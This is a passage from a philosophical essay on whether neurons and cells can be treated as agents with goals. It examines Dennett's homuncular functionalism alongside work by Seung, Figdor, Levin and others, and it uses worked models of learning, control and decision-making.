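Here *r* is 1 for a release and 0 for a failure, *R* is the reward that follows, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. If *p* is 0.3 and the reward is 1, a release raises *q* by 0.7η and a failure lowers it by 0.3η.

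Now let the reward average *R*₁ after a release and *R*₀ after a failure. Releases happen with probability *p* and failures with probability 1 − *p*, so the average change in *q* is

η × [*p*(1 − *p*)*R*₁ − (1 − *p*)*pR*₀] = η × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

The synapse therefore becomes more likely to release exactly when releasing tends to bring more reward. The expression is also η times the slope of the average reward with respect to *q*, so a network of such synapses moves towards higher reward although no part of it calculates the slope. Seung showed in simulations that such a network can learn a desired computation, and newer work such as *Reward-optimizing learning using stochastic release plasticity* builds on the same idea.

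"Hedonistic" is a memorable description of this synapse, but anyone who has the formula can make the same predictions without it. An intentional description can still help a theorist find the mechanism that replaces the homunculus. *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019) begins by treating neurons as agents that try to maximise a long-term reward, and derives from this a rule that needs only simple operations, such as addition and keeping a running total that fades. Each synapse can apply the rule using quantities available nearby.

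Seung's synapses also differ from Dennett's neurons in having nothing to compete for. They all respond to the same reward signal, so what is good for one is good for all of them.

In *Nano-intentionality*, the biologist Tecumseh Fitch (2008) came closer to describing a neuron with needs of its own. He argued that living eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus, like ours and those of yeast) have goals in a small but genuine way. A cell can rearrange its own structure in response to damage, the distribution of nutrients, or other events in its own history. Fitch considered this capacity a necessary building block for minds, and pointed out that no existing computer or computer component has it.

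Fitch set out to defend the view that some things are intrinsically about something, which Dennett had long denied. Yet Conscious Entities (2008) reports that Dennett called the dispute a misunderstanding and said he agreed with Fitch. According to the blog, he agreed because he does not mind the word "intrinsic" as long as the account behind it is naturalistic, and Fitch's account relies only on evolution and known biology.

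The blog itself argued that an amoeba is well suited to go on living just as a dark cloud is well suited to rain, and that we read any further purpose into the amoeba. One reader replied that a cloud reacts to a second gust of wind just as it did to the first, while a cell can "remember" a solution by changing its structure. This difference distinguishes cells from clouds, but not from a computer that simulates an amoeba molecule by molecule, and the blog questioned why such a computer should lack what the amoeba has.

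The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued that living things have purposes of their own, while machines get theirs from the people who build them. Dennett reviewed Deacon's book *Incomplete Nature*, and Omniorthogonal's *romantic science or something missing* (2014) reports that the book had led him to start "re-examining fundamental working assumptions". The book came out after the 2008 essay, so it may have strengthened Dennett's change of mind but did not start it.

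### How much can one neuron compute?

Gessell and De Brigard list several discoveries that make the neuron look less like a switch. Neurons pass signals through synapses and also through direct physical links called gap junctions. They can release chemicals into the space around them and so influence whole circuits. They can send one another genetic material that may cause inactive cells to change as if they had been active. A single neuron also seems able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time.

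Beniaguev, Segev and London, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, measured this complexity in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2021) by testing how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They started with a textbook model neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with only one hidden unit could predict when this model would fire, scoring 0.9971 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

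The researchers then used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites and many kinds of electrical channel. This time they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to get a good fit. It predicted the cell's firing to the millisecond with a score of 0.9911. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let through more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. When the researchers removed the receptors' contribution, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well.

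Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that seven layers is an upper bound, since their training might have missed a smaller network that works. Their method can also be used to compare neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies it to models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, and finds that networks of every depth tested imitate the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

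These results are evidence against the view that a neuron is a logic gate, but they do not show that it is an agent. A function can be very complicated without serving any goal of the thing that computes it, and the network in this study predicts the simulated cell's firing from its inputs alone, without attributing goals to the cell. It also runs several orders of magnitude faster than the biophysical simulation, so it is a practical substitute as well as an accurate one. If anything, the study is evidence that we don't need an intentional description of how a neuron turns inputs into spikes. It could not test whether neurons compete, because the simulated cell had no supplies to run out of and could not die.

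### A neuron that controls its surroundings

A more recent theory does give the neuron something like a goal. In *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*, Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024) propose that a neuron uses its output to steer its surroundings towards a desired state. Those surroundings include the other neurons in its circuit and sometimes the world outside the body. The neuron gets feedback on whether it has reached that state because the effects of its signals eventually come back to it as inputs.

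In the simplest case, one number *x* describes the surroundings and the neuron's output is *u*. At the next step, the surroundings will be

*x*(next) = *ax* + *bu*

Suppose the desired state is zero, *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.5. With no output, any disturbance grows by a fifth at each step. An output of *u* = −(*a*/*b*)*x*, or −2.4*x*, cancels it in one step.

A neuron can't know *a* and *b* in advance, but with the method that Moore and colleagues borrow from engineering, it can work directly from past experience. Suppose that *x* was 1 twice before. The first time, the neuron's output was 0 and *x* became 1.2. The second time, its output was 1 and *x* became 1.7. Since the system is linear, any weighted sum of these two episodes is another possible episode. Taking 3.4 times the first and subtracting 2.4 times the second gives an episode in which *x* starts at 1, the output is −2.4, and *x*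 ends at 0. The neuron can therefore find the right output without using *a* or *b*.

The method fails if the neuron always follows the same rule, because its history then contains no evidence of what a different output would have done. In simulations, a controller of this kind could not adapt when its surroundings changed, but adding a little noise to its output fixed this. Moore and colleagues suggest this is one reason brains are so noisy. They also use the model to explain why neurons fire irregularly when experimenters inject a constant current, but very precisely when the current varies. In their account, the irregular firing occurs because a constant input gives the controller too little variety to learn from, whereas the usual explanation is random noise in the cell's ion channels.

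The theory also fits a well-known pattern in learning, in which a synapse tends to grow stronger if its input arrives just before the neuron fires and weaker if it arrives just after. The theory helps make sense of the weakening because a later input, although it cannot have caused the firing, gives a controller information about whether its last output worked.

Moore and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from five kinds of cell in blowflies, mice, salamanders, fruit flies and rats. They estimated how each cell's firing depended on its recent inputs and on its own recent firing. Both kinds of dependence changed when the statistics of the input changed, but existing theories had not predicted the change in how cells depended on their own firing. The experimenters had isolated these neurons from their normal feedback, so the recordings do not show any neuron bringing its surroundings to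 a desired state. Moore and colleagues call each of their explanations "only circumstantial evidence", and base their argument on the number of these explanations.

Even if Moore and colleagues are right, a controller may need only the design stance. A thermostat also has a target, and we can predict its behaviour just as well by describing its switch. The controller neuron is closer to the animal that has many ways of seeking food, because it learns and can reach the same target by different means when its surroundings change. But one algorithm covers all of these cases, and Moore and colleagues use it to make their predictions. They also distinguish their model from theories that treat neurons as agents maximising a reward. Their suggestion that the model may apply to other types of cell is hard to reconcile with Dennett's contrast between competitive neurons and the obedient cells in the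 rest of the body.

### Do neurons really compete?

The remapping experiments that Dennett cited in 2013 are more relevant to competition, since cells did take on new work. A participant in *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* objected that the brain might simply be balancing its load. Programmers often store data in a red-black tree, a structure whose branches are evened out when one gets too long. The program does this by applying a few local rules, none of which is stated in terms of branch length, though the tree looks as if it is trying to stay balanced. Another participant answered that bacteria choose the better of two nutrients, and that neurons are far more complicated.

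The comparison with bacteria shows that a single cell could have goals, but not that goals explain remapping. Dennett describes the fate of an unemployed neuron as a chain of causes, in which it loses its input, then neuromodulators, then receptors, and finally dies. A biologist could test each link without asking how the cell benefits. Asking that question may well have led to the idea of the chain, as it did to the learning rules, but this only shows that the intentional description is a good source of hypotheses. To show that it is needed, Dennett would have to find predictions that the chain does not supply.

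Another objection in the same discussion concerns natural selection. Biologists can safely speak of selfish genes because they know that selection eliminates genes that fail to spread, but it is less clear what would make a neuron selfish. Some participants suggested that because many neurons die early in life, the survivors might be the ones that behaved in self-preserving ways. However, mature neurons do not divide, as Dennett stressed in distinguishing them from cancer cells. A successful neuron therefore leaves no descendants to inherit its behaviour, so selection has little chance to build up selfishness within one lifetime.

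Early cell death is still the most literal example of neurons competing to survive. Vertebrate embryos produce many more neurons than they keep. Some neurons that grow towards a muscle or another target depend on it for a limited supply of proteins, such as nerve growth factor, and die if they get too little. Dennett's argument needs a case like this, in which a neuron's supplies depend on its connections. But biologists can predict the outcome from the amount of protein available, and can explain the arrangement from the design stance, as a way of matching the number of neurons to the size of the target. The example also concerns how a nervous system develops, while Dennett's marketplace is supposed to operate in a working brain.

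Better evidence would be a neuron that protected its own supplies or activity in ways that harmed the brain, and changed how it did so as its circumstances changed. One participant noticed that Dennett's 2013 passage describes no such case.

Fitch's example of a cell rebuilding itself is the best candidate for a case where we need an intentional description. Nobody has a workable model that predicts in detail how a living neuron will respond to an unfamiliar injury, but we can make a rough prediction by expecting the cell to do what restores its structure and nutrient supply. However, this treats the neuron as a living cell looking after itself, and it helps to explain thought only if how the neuron does so changes the signals it sends.

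## Must the parts be less intelligent than the whole, and must the descent end?

Homuncular functionalism requires that the parts of a mind be less intelligent than the whole, and that the division continue until no intelligence is left. Both requirements are hard to reconcile with Dennett's enterprising neurons. If a neuron really wants things, then a part has a capacity that was supposed to belong to the whole person. And if neurons can be agents, perhaps their parts can be too.

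### Can part of a person believe something?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes, decides or remembers, because these words apply only to whole animals. This objection would stop the method at its first step. They called the mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, connects it to Anthony Kenny's earlier "homunculus fallacy" and to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say something sees or is blind, hears or is deaf, only if it is a living human being or behaves like one.

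Bennett and Hacker's claim concerns what words mean. We call a man forgetful because he misses appointments and goes back for his keys, and a hippocampus does nothing like that. On their view, no experiment could show that a hippocampus remembers, because "the hippocampus remembers" has no clear sense. They still let scientists apply a psychological word to a part in a derived sense, by analogy, as a homonym, or as a metaphor.

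Dennett's reply relies on analogy. Figdor reports him as saying that when we apply psychological words to parts, we ascribe only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the usual capacities. His everyday word for this was "sorta". The profile *daniel dennett* (2017) mentions his love of the phrase "sort of" and gives his view that animals sort of have selves. In the same way, part of the visual system might sorta believe there is an edge on the left. It carries that information and other parts act on it, but it can't doubt the belief or put it into words.

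Balderas Rosas thinks that Bennett and Hacker's criticism leaves Dennett with two dilemmas. First, if he ascribes beliefs to parts of the brain, he commits the fallacy they describe, and if he doesn't, he can't apply the intentional stance to the brain at all. Second, if he replaces psychological words with mechanical ones as he moves down to simpler parts, he seems to assume that the mental and the mechanical are different kinds of thing, which is dualism, but if he keeps the psychological words, he has explained nothing. Her solution is to use two of the stances together, with the intentional stance specifying the task a part performs and the design stance explaining how the part performs it. The vocabulary changes because the question has changed, and this does not require two kinds of thing.

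This is a good answer as long as "sorta" means something definite. It does when we say that the circuit that picks the larger of two numbers sorta compares them, because we can say exactly what the circuit lacks. It handles only the numbers from 0 to 3 and can do nothing with the result except pass on a score. Nobody can yet say as precisely what is missing when a neuron sorta wants dopamine.

Figdor objects that the word "sorta" protects the theory from counterevidence. If biologists found that a single cell has a memory, a homuncular functionalist could always reply that this is only sorta memory, because real memory belongs to the whole animal. No discovery could then show that a part shares a capacity with the whole, and the rule that parts must be simpler would be true by definition.

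### Planets rotate, and so do their nuclei

Figdor also argues that the rule was never needed, because explanations in other sciences routinely break it. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valves. Piano strings vibrate as their molecules do, and planets rotate as the nuclei of their atoms do. She cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who made a similar point in 1980 about Freud's unconscious, which was itself complex. Many people rejected Freud's theory, but not because the parts it proposed were too intelligent.

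These examples differ in how much the repetition explains. The camshaft's lifting is one step in how the machine lifts a box, but a planet's rotation does not come from the spins of its nuclei, which point in nearly all directions and almost cancel out. The planet example shows only that a part can harmlessly do what the whole does, but that is enough to refute a ban on repetition.

Figdor gives two reasons why nobody finds rotation mysterious at any scale. We are familiar with it from spinning tops and ballerinas, and we have equations of angular momentum that we can use to tell whether something is rotating, whatever it is made of. She thinks psychology can now meet both conditions. We know deciding and predicting from our own experience, and mathematical models are starting to provide an objective test for them.

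Her main example is the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options. An experimenter shows somebody a blurred image and asks for one key if it is a house and another if it is a face. In the model, the person keeps a running total of the evidence, *x*, which changes from moment to moment by

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

The *drift rate*, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, and it is higher for a clearer image. The second term adds random noise, where d*W* is a random step with variance d*t*, and *s* sets the size of the noise. The total, *x*, starts at *z*, which is between 0 and *a*. The person gives the correct answer if *x* reaches *a* first and the wrong answer if it reaches 0 first. So *a* measures how much evidence the person demands, and *z* measures any initial bias. The model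 also adds a constant to the response time to cover the time spent seeing the image and pressing the key.

If the person starts without bias, at *z* = *a*/2, the standard solution gives

Chance of an error = 1/(1 + e^(*av*/*s*²))

Average decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*av*/2*s*²)

Setting *s* to 1 and measuring time in seconds gives the following results:

| Image | *v* | *a* | Errors | Average decision time |
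|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, person told to hurry | 1 | 2 | 11.9% | 0.76 s |
| Clear, person told to be accurate | 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.93 s |
| Blurred, person told to hurry | 0.5 | 2 | 26.9% | 0.92 s |

The model captures the familiar trade-off between speed and accuracy, and it also applies to animals we might not expect to make decisions. Figdor cites a 2014 study by Dasgupta and colleagues, who used it to examine whether a genetic flaw that also occurs in humans affects how fruit flies decide. Figdor considers the model objective because researchers had to find out by experiment where it applies, and could not know beforehand whether it would fit flies.

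But a fruit fly is a whole animal, so this example applies the idea of deciding to another species but not to a part of anything. The equation also fits some things that don't decide. A grain of pollen drifting in a slow current between two sticky walls moves according to the same formula, with *v* as the speed of the current and *s* as the jostling of water molecules. If the walls are further apart, the grain takes longer to reach one and ends up on the upstream wall less often.

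Figdor has part of an answer, because she concedes that a good fit doesn't guarantee that the words we use to interpret the equation keep their meaning. But this concession weakens the case for deciding more than the case for rotation. Angular momentum depends on mass, distance and speed, which we can measure in a ballerina or a nucleus without first knowing whether it rotates. To apply the drift-diffusion model as a model of deciding, we must already regard *x* as evidence. We can therefore use the model to test whether something that uses evidence makes decisions as we do, but not whether it uses evidence.

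### Predicting, from the dog to the cell

Temporal-difference learning is a better example for Figdor's purpose because its inventors meant it to apply to both wholes and parts. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto based their 1981 theory on data about animal learning, but suggested that groups of neurons might learn the same way. In 2001, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used the model in a network simulation of activity recorded from real neurons.

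The learner assigns each situation a value, *V*, which is its current prediction of the reward to come. When one situation gives way to the next, the learner changes the value of the earlier one by

α × [*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(earlier)]

Here *r* is any reward that has just arrived, α sets the speed of learning, and γ makes distant rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the learner predicted.

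Suppose that a dog hears a bell, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The values of the bell and the light both start at 0. On the first trial, the bell leads only to a light worth nothing, so the bell's value stays at 0. The food then raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the bell leads to a light worth 0.5, so the bell's value rises to 0.25, and the food raises the light's value to 0.75. After enough trials, both values approach 1, and the dog expects food as soon as it hears the bell.

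If a group of neurons inside the dog follows the same rule, then the dog predicts food partly because one of its parts does. Figdor is right that this is a good explanation, even though it breaks the requirement that a part have a different and simpler capacity than the whole. It works because following the rule takes only storing a number, subtracting and multiplying, all of which a machine with no intelligence can do. The model that defines this kind of prediction therefore also discharges the homunculus, since it explains how a part can make the prediction without intelligence.

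Without a mechanism of this sort, the repetition would have explained much less. Figdor borrows an example from Sober about an organism that digests its food partly because parasites inside it digest. We learn from this where some of the digesting happens, but we would still want to know how anything gets energy from food, and how the same laws apply to the host and the parasite. Likewise, someone who learned only that a person decides because a brain region decides would know where to look next, but wouldn't know how deciding works.

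Figdor accepts that an explanation is incomplete until someone has shown how the parts at each level do what they do. So she still requires a mechanism, but her argument removes the requirement that the parts be less intelligent than the whole. Her remaining disagreement with Dennett is about words. He would call the neurons' prediction "sorta" prediction, while she would call it prediction and say that explaining a capacity doesn't eliminate it.

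### Agents made of smaller agents

Dennett himself added to the doubts about whether the descent must end. In 2020 he and the biologist Michael Levin published "Cognition All the Way Down" in Aeon. In the essay's opening, reposted on a science forum by C C (2020), they argue that biologists have become too cautious about goals. Newton's laws predict the path of a ball at the top of a hill but are useless for predicting what a mouse there will do. They admit that seeing purposes everywhere is a mistake, but think that missing a purpose that is there is also a mistake. They put all systems on a continuum of agency, rejecting the idea that humans have real goals and everything else has only "as if" goals.

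The essay attributes intelligence to lower levels than Dennett had before. Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020), a hostile review, quotes a passage in which Levin and Dennett say that any cognitive agent can consist of smaller agents with smaller goals. Another passage distributes intelligence among "smart tissues and cells and proofreading enzymes and ribosomes". Enzymes and ribosomes are molecular machines, as are the motor proteins that Dennett had called "motiveless automata" three years earlier.

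Taken alone, that list would leave no level without motives, but the same essay calls us "physical mechanisms made of physical mechanisms" and describes cells as agents whose agendas may be unthinking. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short notice of the essay, quotes another limit, that cells are like "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents. Levin has since kept both mechanism and agency in his account. *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (Levin and Watson, 2025) calls the conflict between molecular mechanisms and goal-driven agents only a "seeming incongruity".

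Dennett was more explicit in the podcast interview *Cognition all the way down*, when Challenger asked both men what agency looks like in a cell. He answered that biologists should look for ways to trick the system into a mistake. He reasoned that a stone can't make mistakes, so anything that can must be using information, and the kind of mistake it makes is a clue to how it works. "In the end, we want to get to mechanism," he said, and questions in mental terms help us get there. This is still the method of *Brainstorms*, which assumes intelligence at first and explains it later.

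The essay therefore allows us to describe enzymes in intentional terms but gives no reason to think we need to. When a proofreading enzyme adds a wrong letter while copying DNA, the letter fits badly, which slows the copying and gives the loose end time to slip into a second site on the enzyme, where a chemical reaction cuts the letter off. We can call this noticing a mistake, but we lose no predictions if we don't. Levin and Dennett make a stronger claim about cells and tissues, that biologists who refuse to speak of goals will miss the most efficient ways to predict and control them. That claim needs evidence from particular cases.

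### How much better than chance?

One attempt to supply such evidence with numbers came in 2025. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, treat intelligence as efficient search. They describe a problem by the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that physics forbids, a measure of how good each state is, and the number of steps the system can look ahead. They then compare the average cost for the system to reach its goal with the average cost for a random walk through the same states:

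*K* = log₁₀(cost of random walk / cost for the system)

A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means that it is ten times more efficient.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's simplest case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, away. Measurements of amoebas moving at random give a motility coefficient of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. A random walk takes roughly the square of the distance divided by this coefficient, or 250 to 333 minutes (15,000 to 20,000 seconds). Chis-Ciure and Levin put the directed journey at about 100 seconds. The amoeba is then 150 to 200 times faster than a random walk, and *K* is between 2.18 and 2.30.

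They point out that another common formula for the random walk would halve its time and lower *K* by 0.3. The figure of 100 seconds affects *K* more. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the amoeba extends a temporary foot about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each foot moved the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take about 500 seconds, and *K* would be only 1.5 to 1.6.

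The other case is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. In an experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019), worms lived in water containing barium chloride, which blocks some of the channels cells use to control their voltage. About 83% lost their heads within three days. By day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium. In the new heads, about 2,700 of the worm's genetic sequences, or 2% of those analyzed, differed in activity from usual. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so the worms had not changed genetically.

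To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If each of the worm's 100,000 or so stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

This number depends almost entirely on the blind search we imagine. With five genes instead of ten, the same calculation gives a *K* of about 8.6. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If one in a billion did, the original score would fall from 21 to 12. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as its random baseline, and they see it as a strength that the measure makes researchers state their assumptions. But they also call the flatworm's score a minimum, which isn't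 justified unless we know how many combinations would have worked.

A worm could also score just as high without searching. If its cells inherited a fixed response to any disturbance of their voltage, and that response happened to work against barium, the worm would recover just as quickly.

### A marble scores as well as an amoeba

A useful test of *K* is to calculate it for the ball in Levin and Dennett's example. A ball at the top of a ramp divided into 100 equal steps takes 100 steps to reach the bottom. A random walker that starts there, moves one step up or down each time, and turns back whenever it reaches the top needs 100², or 10,000, steps on average. If every step counts equally, the ball's *K* is log₁₀(10,000/100) = 2, close to the amoeba's score.

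The same marble scores 3 on a ramp of 1,000 steps. The amoeba's score rises with distance for the same reason: the number of steps in a random walk grows with the square of the distance, while the number in a direct journey grows only in proportion to it. *K* doesn't correct for the difficulty of the task here, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say it does.

They could answer that the marble has no goal, since their definition requires the measure of how good a state is to reflect the system's own objectives. But then we have to know which systems have objectives before we can calculate *K*, so calculating it can't tell us which ones do. They add in a footnote that in a related version of the theory, the best search is a steepest descent on free energy, which roughly measures how badly a system's expectations match what happens to it, so a perfect agent in that version does move downhill like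 the marble, though on a mathematical surface.

The marble has only one way to get to the bottom. Chis-Ciure and Levin quote William James's definition of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of reaching it. A marble stops at the first dip in the ramp, whereas a mouse will move away from the cheese to get around a wall. Neither of the two calculations includes an obstacle like this, so *K* leaves out variable means, the part of James's definition that separates the mouse from the marble.

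Levin's experiments come closer to testing it. He told Challenger about "Picasso tadpoles", whose eyes, nostrils and jaws the researchers had moved to the wrong places. The parts took new routes and still formed largely normal frog faces. However, a marble in a round bowl also reaches the bottom from any starting point. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes a case that is harder to compare to a marble. The wall of a small tube in a newt's kidney is normally eight to ten cells around. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, so fewer make up the wall. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube. It does this with its internal skeleton, while a normal tube depends on communication between cells.

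This kind of case passes the unity condition. The two mechanisms differ, but the cases are united by their result, a tube, so a biologist who expected the tissue to make a tube would be right in both. Biologists would need such a description until somebody had a workable account of how oversized cells switch from one mechanism to the other.

### The sceptics

Critics of the idea that cells are cognitive have objected to its terminology, the experiments and the comparisons between species. Chis-Ciure and Levin report and answer three of these objections.

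Fred Adams (2018) argues that biologists who find "memory" or "decisions" in cells have merely stretched the meaning of those words. For Adams, a thinking system must have states that are about something and can be wrong. It must also be able to represent a thing under one description without representing it under another. Balderas Rosas illustrates the last requirement with Oedipus, who believes that he has married Jocasta but not that he has married his mother, although Jocasta is his mother.

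Chis-Ciure and Levin again reply with evidence from flatworms. Levin's laboratory used drugs to change the pattern of voltages across a one-headed worm. The worm still looked normal, but when the researchers cut it up, its middle piece grew a head at each end. It did so again after later cuts, with no change to its genes. The pattern therefore stored how many heads to grow after the next cut, which differed from how many the worm had. They add that regeneration can go wrong because tissue misreads such patterns.

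The experiment does show that something in the worm stores a target. But a thermostat also stores a target that differs from the current temperature, keeps it until somebody turns the dial, and can go wrong if it hangs above a lamp. Nothing in the worm corresponds to the difference between thinking of someone as Jocasta and thinking of her as Oedipus's mother. The reply therefore answers Adams only in part, and thermostats would also meet the criteria that it shows the worm meets.

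Loy and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on learning in single-celled organisms. They found that claims of associative learning, the kind Pavlov's dogs displayed, had clear limitations, and that some results had not been replicated. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that the experiments are difficult, but say there is no sharp line between simple learning and cognition. They may be right, but that doesn't make up for a result that other laboratories can't reproduce.

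The third critic, Figdor, had earlier defended attributing the same capacities to parts as to wholes, but in 2022 she objected to a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions" in research on cells. Biologists identify traits partly by their evolutionary history, which is why they count a bat's wing and a beetle's wing as different traits although both are for flying. Figdor thinks that cognitive functions also evolve together with the structures that carry them out, so we can't simply transfer them from brains to cells. Her two positions are compatible, because a part may have the same capacity as the whole as long as somebody shows it with a model and evidence that constrain the claim.

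Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that their measure uses physical quantities specific to each organism. They also say that calling a cell cognitive is a claim about which tools work best for predicting and controlling it, and that this depends on the observer, as in Dennett's intentional stance. This position is sensible, but more modest than the title "Cognition All the Way Down" suggests. It requires them to test whether the cognitive description is needed, and leaves open what the cell is made of.

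### Where an explanation may stop

Levin questioned the idea of a natural stopping place in the same interview with Challenger. He said that biologists who say they want a reductive explanation want one in terms of biochemistry, not "quantum foam", and that they choose to stop there although nothing in science requires it.

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, the philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) had already described this choice of where to stop. They define a mechanism as a set of things and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and a description of them "bottoms out" in components that a field accepts as fundamental enough for its purposes. Some neuroscientists stop at the behaviour of organisms and others at the molecules in nerve cells. Molecular biologists rarely continue to quantum physics,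 because that detail wouldn't matter to their questions.

In molecular biology and molecular neurobiology, Machamer and colleagues find four kinds of activity at the lowest level of explanation. Parts push, turn and fit together; they attract, repel and bond; substances diffuse; and electrical impulses travel. The sodium channel in a nerve cell's membrane illustrates several of these, and its opening can be explained without supposing that the channel knows when to open. A change in voltage repels the positive charges on a spiral section of the channel, the spiral rotates, and a pore opens. Sodium ions then flow in and change the cell's voltage further.

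The level at which decomposition ends can also change. In 1954 James Watson suggested that amino acids line up to form a protein by falling into holes of the right shape in RNA. Biologists later found that the ordering depends on weak chemical bonds and on molecules Watson had not included. This replaced one kind of basic activity with another, but both were mechanical in the broad sense that no part has to understand what it is doing.

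However, an explanation can stop where a field's questions stop without discharging its homunculi. An economist may explain a price by the choices of buyers and sellers and inquire no further, although the buyers and sellers are as intelligent as the economist. The sodium channel is a good stopping place because its explanation uses only charge, shape and movement. Machamer and colleagues distinguish such a case from a *mechanism sketch*, which contains black boxes that nobody can yet fill in. A black box that is supposed to decide or remember, with no account of how, is an undischarged homunculus.

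The claim that decomposing a mind ends in mechanism holds in a weaker form than Dennett gave it in the 1970s. The parts don't have to become less intelligent at every step, and intelligence doesn't have to run out at the same level everywhere, such as the neuron. But wherever an explanation relies on a part that predicts, decides or wants, further explanation must eventually reach components that do none of these things. Different fields can supply different stretches of that further explanation, and some stretches are much shorter than others. For a proofreading enzyme, a little chemistry is enough. For a regenerating flatworm, biologists know a voltage pattern that sets the number of heads, but Levin admitted to Challenger that the worm's cells know how to make a two-headed worm and biologists don't.

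## Do the functions found from above match those found from below?

Suppose biologists could explain everything a neuron does in terms of charge, shape and movement. Functional decomposition would then have ended in mechanism, but we might still have no idea which neurons help a person remember a telephone number. A psychologist who starts with the whole person and a neuroscientist who starts with single cells could each produce a good list of functions, and the two lists might not correspond, which we can call a *level mismatch*. Gessell and De Brigard argue that Dennett had to take this possibility seriously once he described neurons as agents.

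### Encoders, retrievers and property P

Cognitive neuroscientists usually begin from above, dividing a capacity such as memory into simpler jobs. An encoder turns an experience into something the brain can store, and a retriever brings it back later. The researchers then scan people's brains during learning and recall to look for the parts that do these jobs. Gessell and De Brigard describe this as a search for "the dumb homunculi in the brain".

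Dennett shared the aim. They quote his 2017 book, which says that a complete science of consciousness must align the mental states we identify by their contents with the structures in the brain that cause them. Their argument that this may be impossible runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysis from above defines the parts of memory by what they contribute to remembering.
2. Neurons behave in such complex ways that we need the intentional stance to describe them from below.
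3. An intentional description of a system mentions only what matters to that system.
4. What matters to a neuron, or to a network of neurons, may be irrelevant to what the person is doing.
5. So nothing guarantees that the functions found from below correspond to those found from above.

The third premise comes from Dennett's comparison between neurons and bacteria. We describe a bacterium in terms of things that matter to it, such as food and poison. Dennett thought that neurons care about information as well as energy and repair, because they wire themselves together to detect *affordances*, the opportunities for action that a situation offers. Gessell and De Brigard connect this to predictive coding, the theory that networks of neurons constantly predict their own input and adjust when those predictions are wrong.

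They then imagine a network that predicts whether some property P is present. A researcher working from below identifies this as the network's function, and the network may belong to a larger one that has a function of its own. Meanwhile, a psychologist has analyzed in detail how people remember, and P appears nowhere in the analysis. Neither researcher has made a mistake, but the psychologist's analysis contains no function for the network.

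Gessell and De Brigard leave P abstract, but a lot depends on what P is. It might be novelty, the property of being unlike anything that happened recently. An analysis that lists only encoding and retrieval leaves novelty out. But a brain that stored everything would waste much effort, so a good encoder needs some way to tell which events are worth storing, and a network that predicts novelty could provide one. In that case the psychologist's analysis was merely too coarse, and a finer one would include P.

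Now let P be a chemical shortage that affects only the network's own cells, which send out signals to correct it. Those signals might disturb a person's memory, but no finer analysis of remembering would include them. This would be a real mismatch between the functions found from above and those found from below. The argument shows only that such cases are possible.

Gessell and De Brigard rightly reject the defense that Dennett only moved the bottom of the hierarchy from the neuron to the parts inside it. Even if motor proteins and microtubules explain how a neuron helps to predict P, we still don't know what predicting P has to do with remembering. Likewise, we could know everything about how a clerk's muscles work without knowing which department the clerk belongs to.

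The second premise is the weakest, since the evidence so far gives little reason to think that we need the intentional stance to predict neurons. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A neuroscientist could describe the same network from the design stance, as a device that gives a certain output when P is present, and P would still be missing from the analysis of remembering. So the danger of a mismatch already existed when Dennett thought of neurons as obedient clerks, though calling them agents made it easier to see.

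If the two sets of functions don't match, it is unclear how to interpret a brain scan. A part of the brain that becomes active while someone learns a list of words might be encoding the words, or it might be doing something that makes sense only in terms of what matters to its neurons. Gessell and De Brigard think there may be no clean mapping between psychological categories and neural structures, or that researchers may find several plausible but incompatible mappings.

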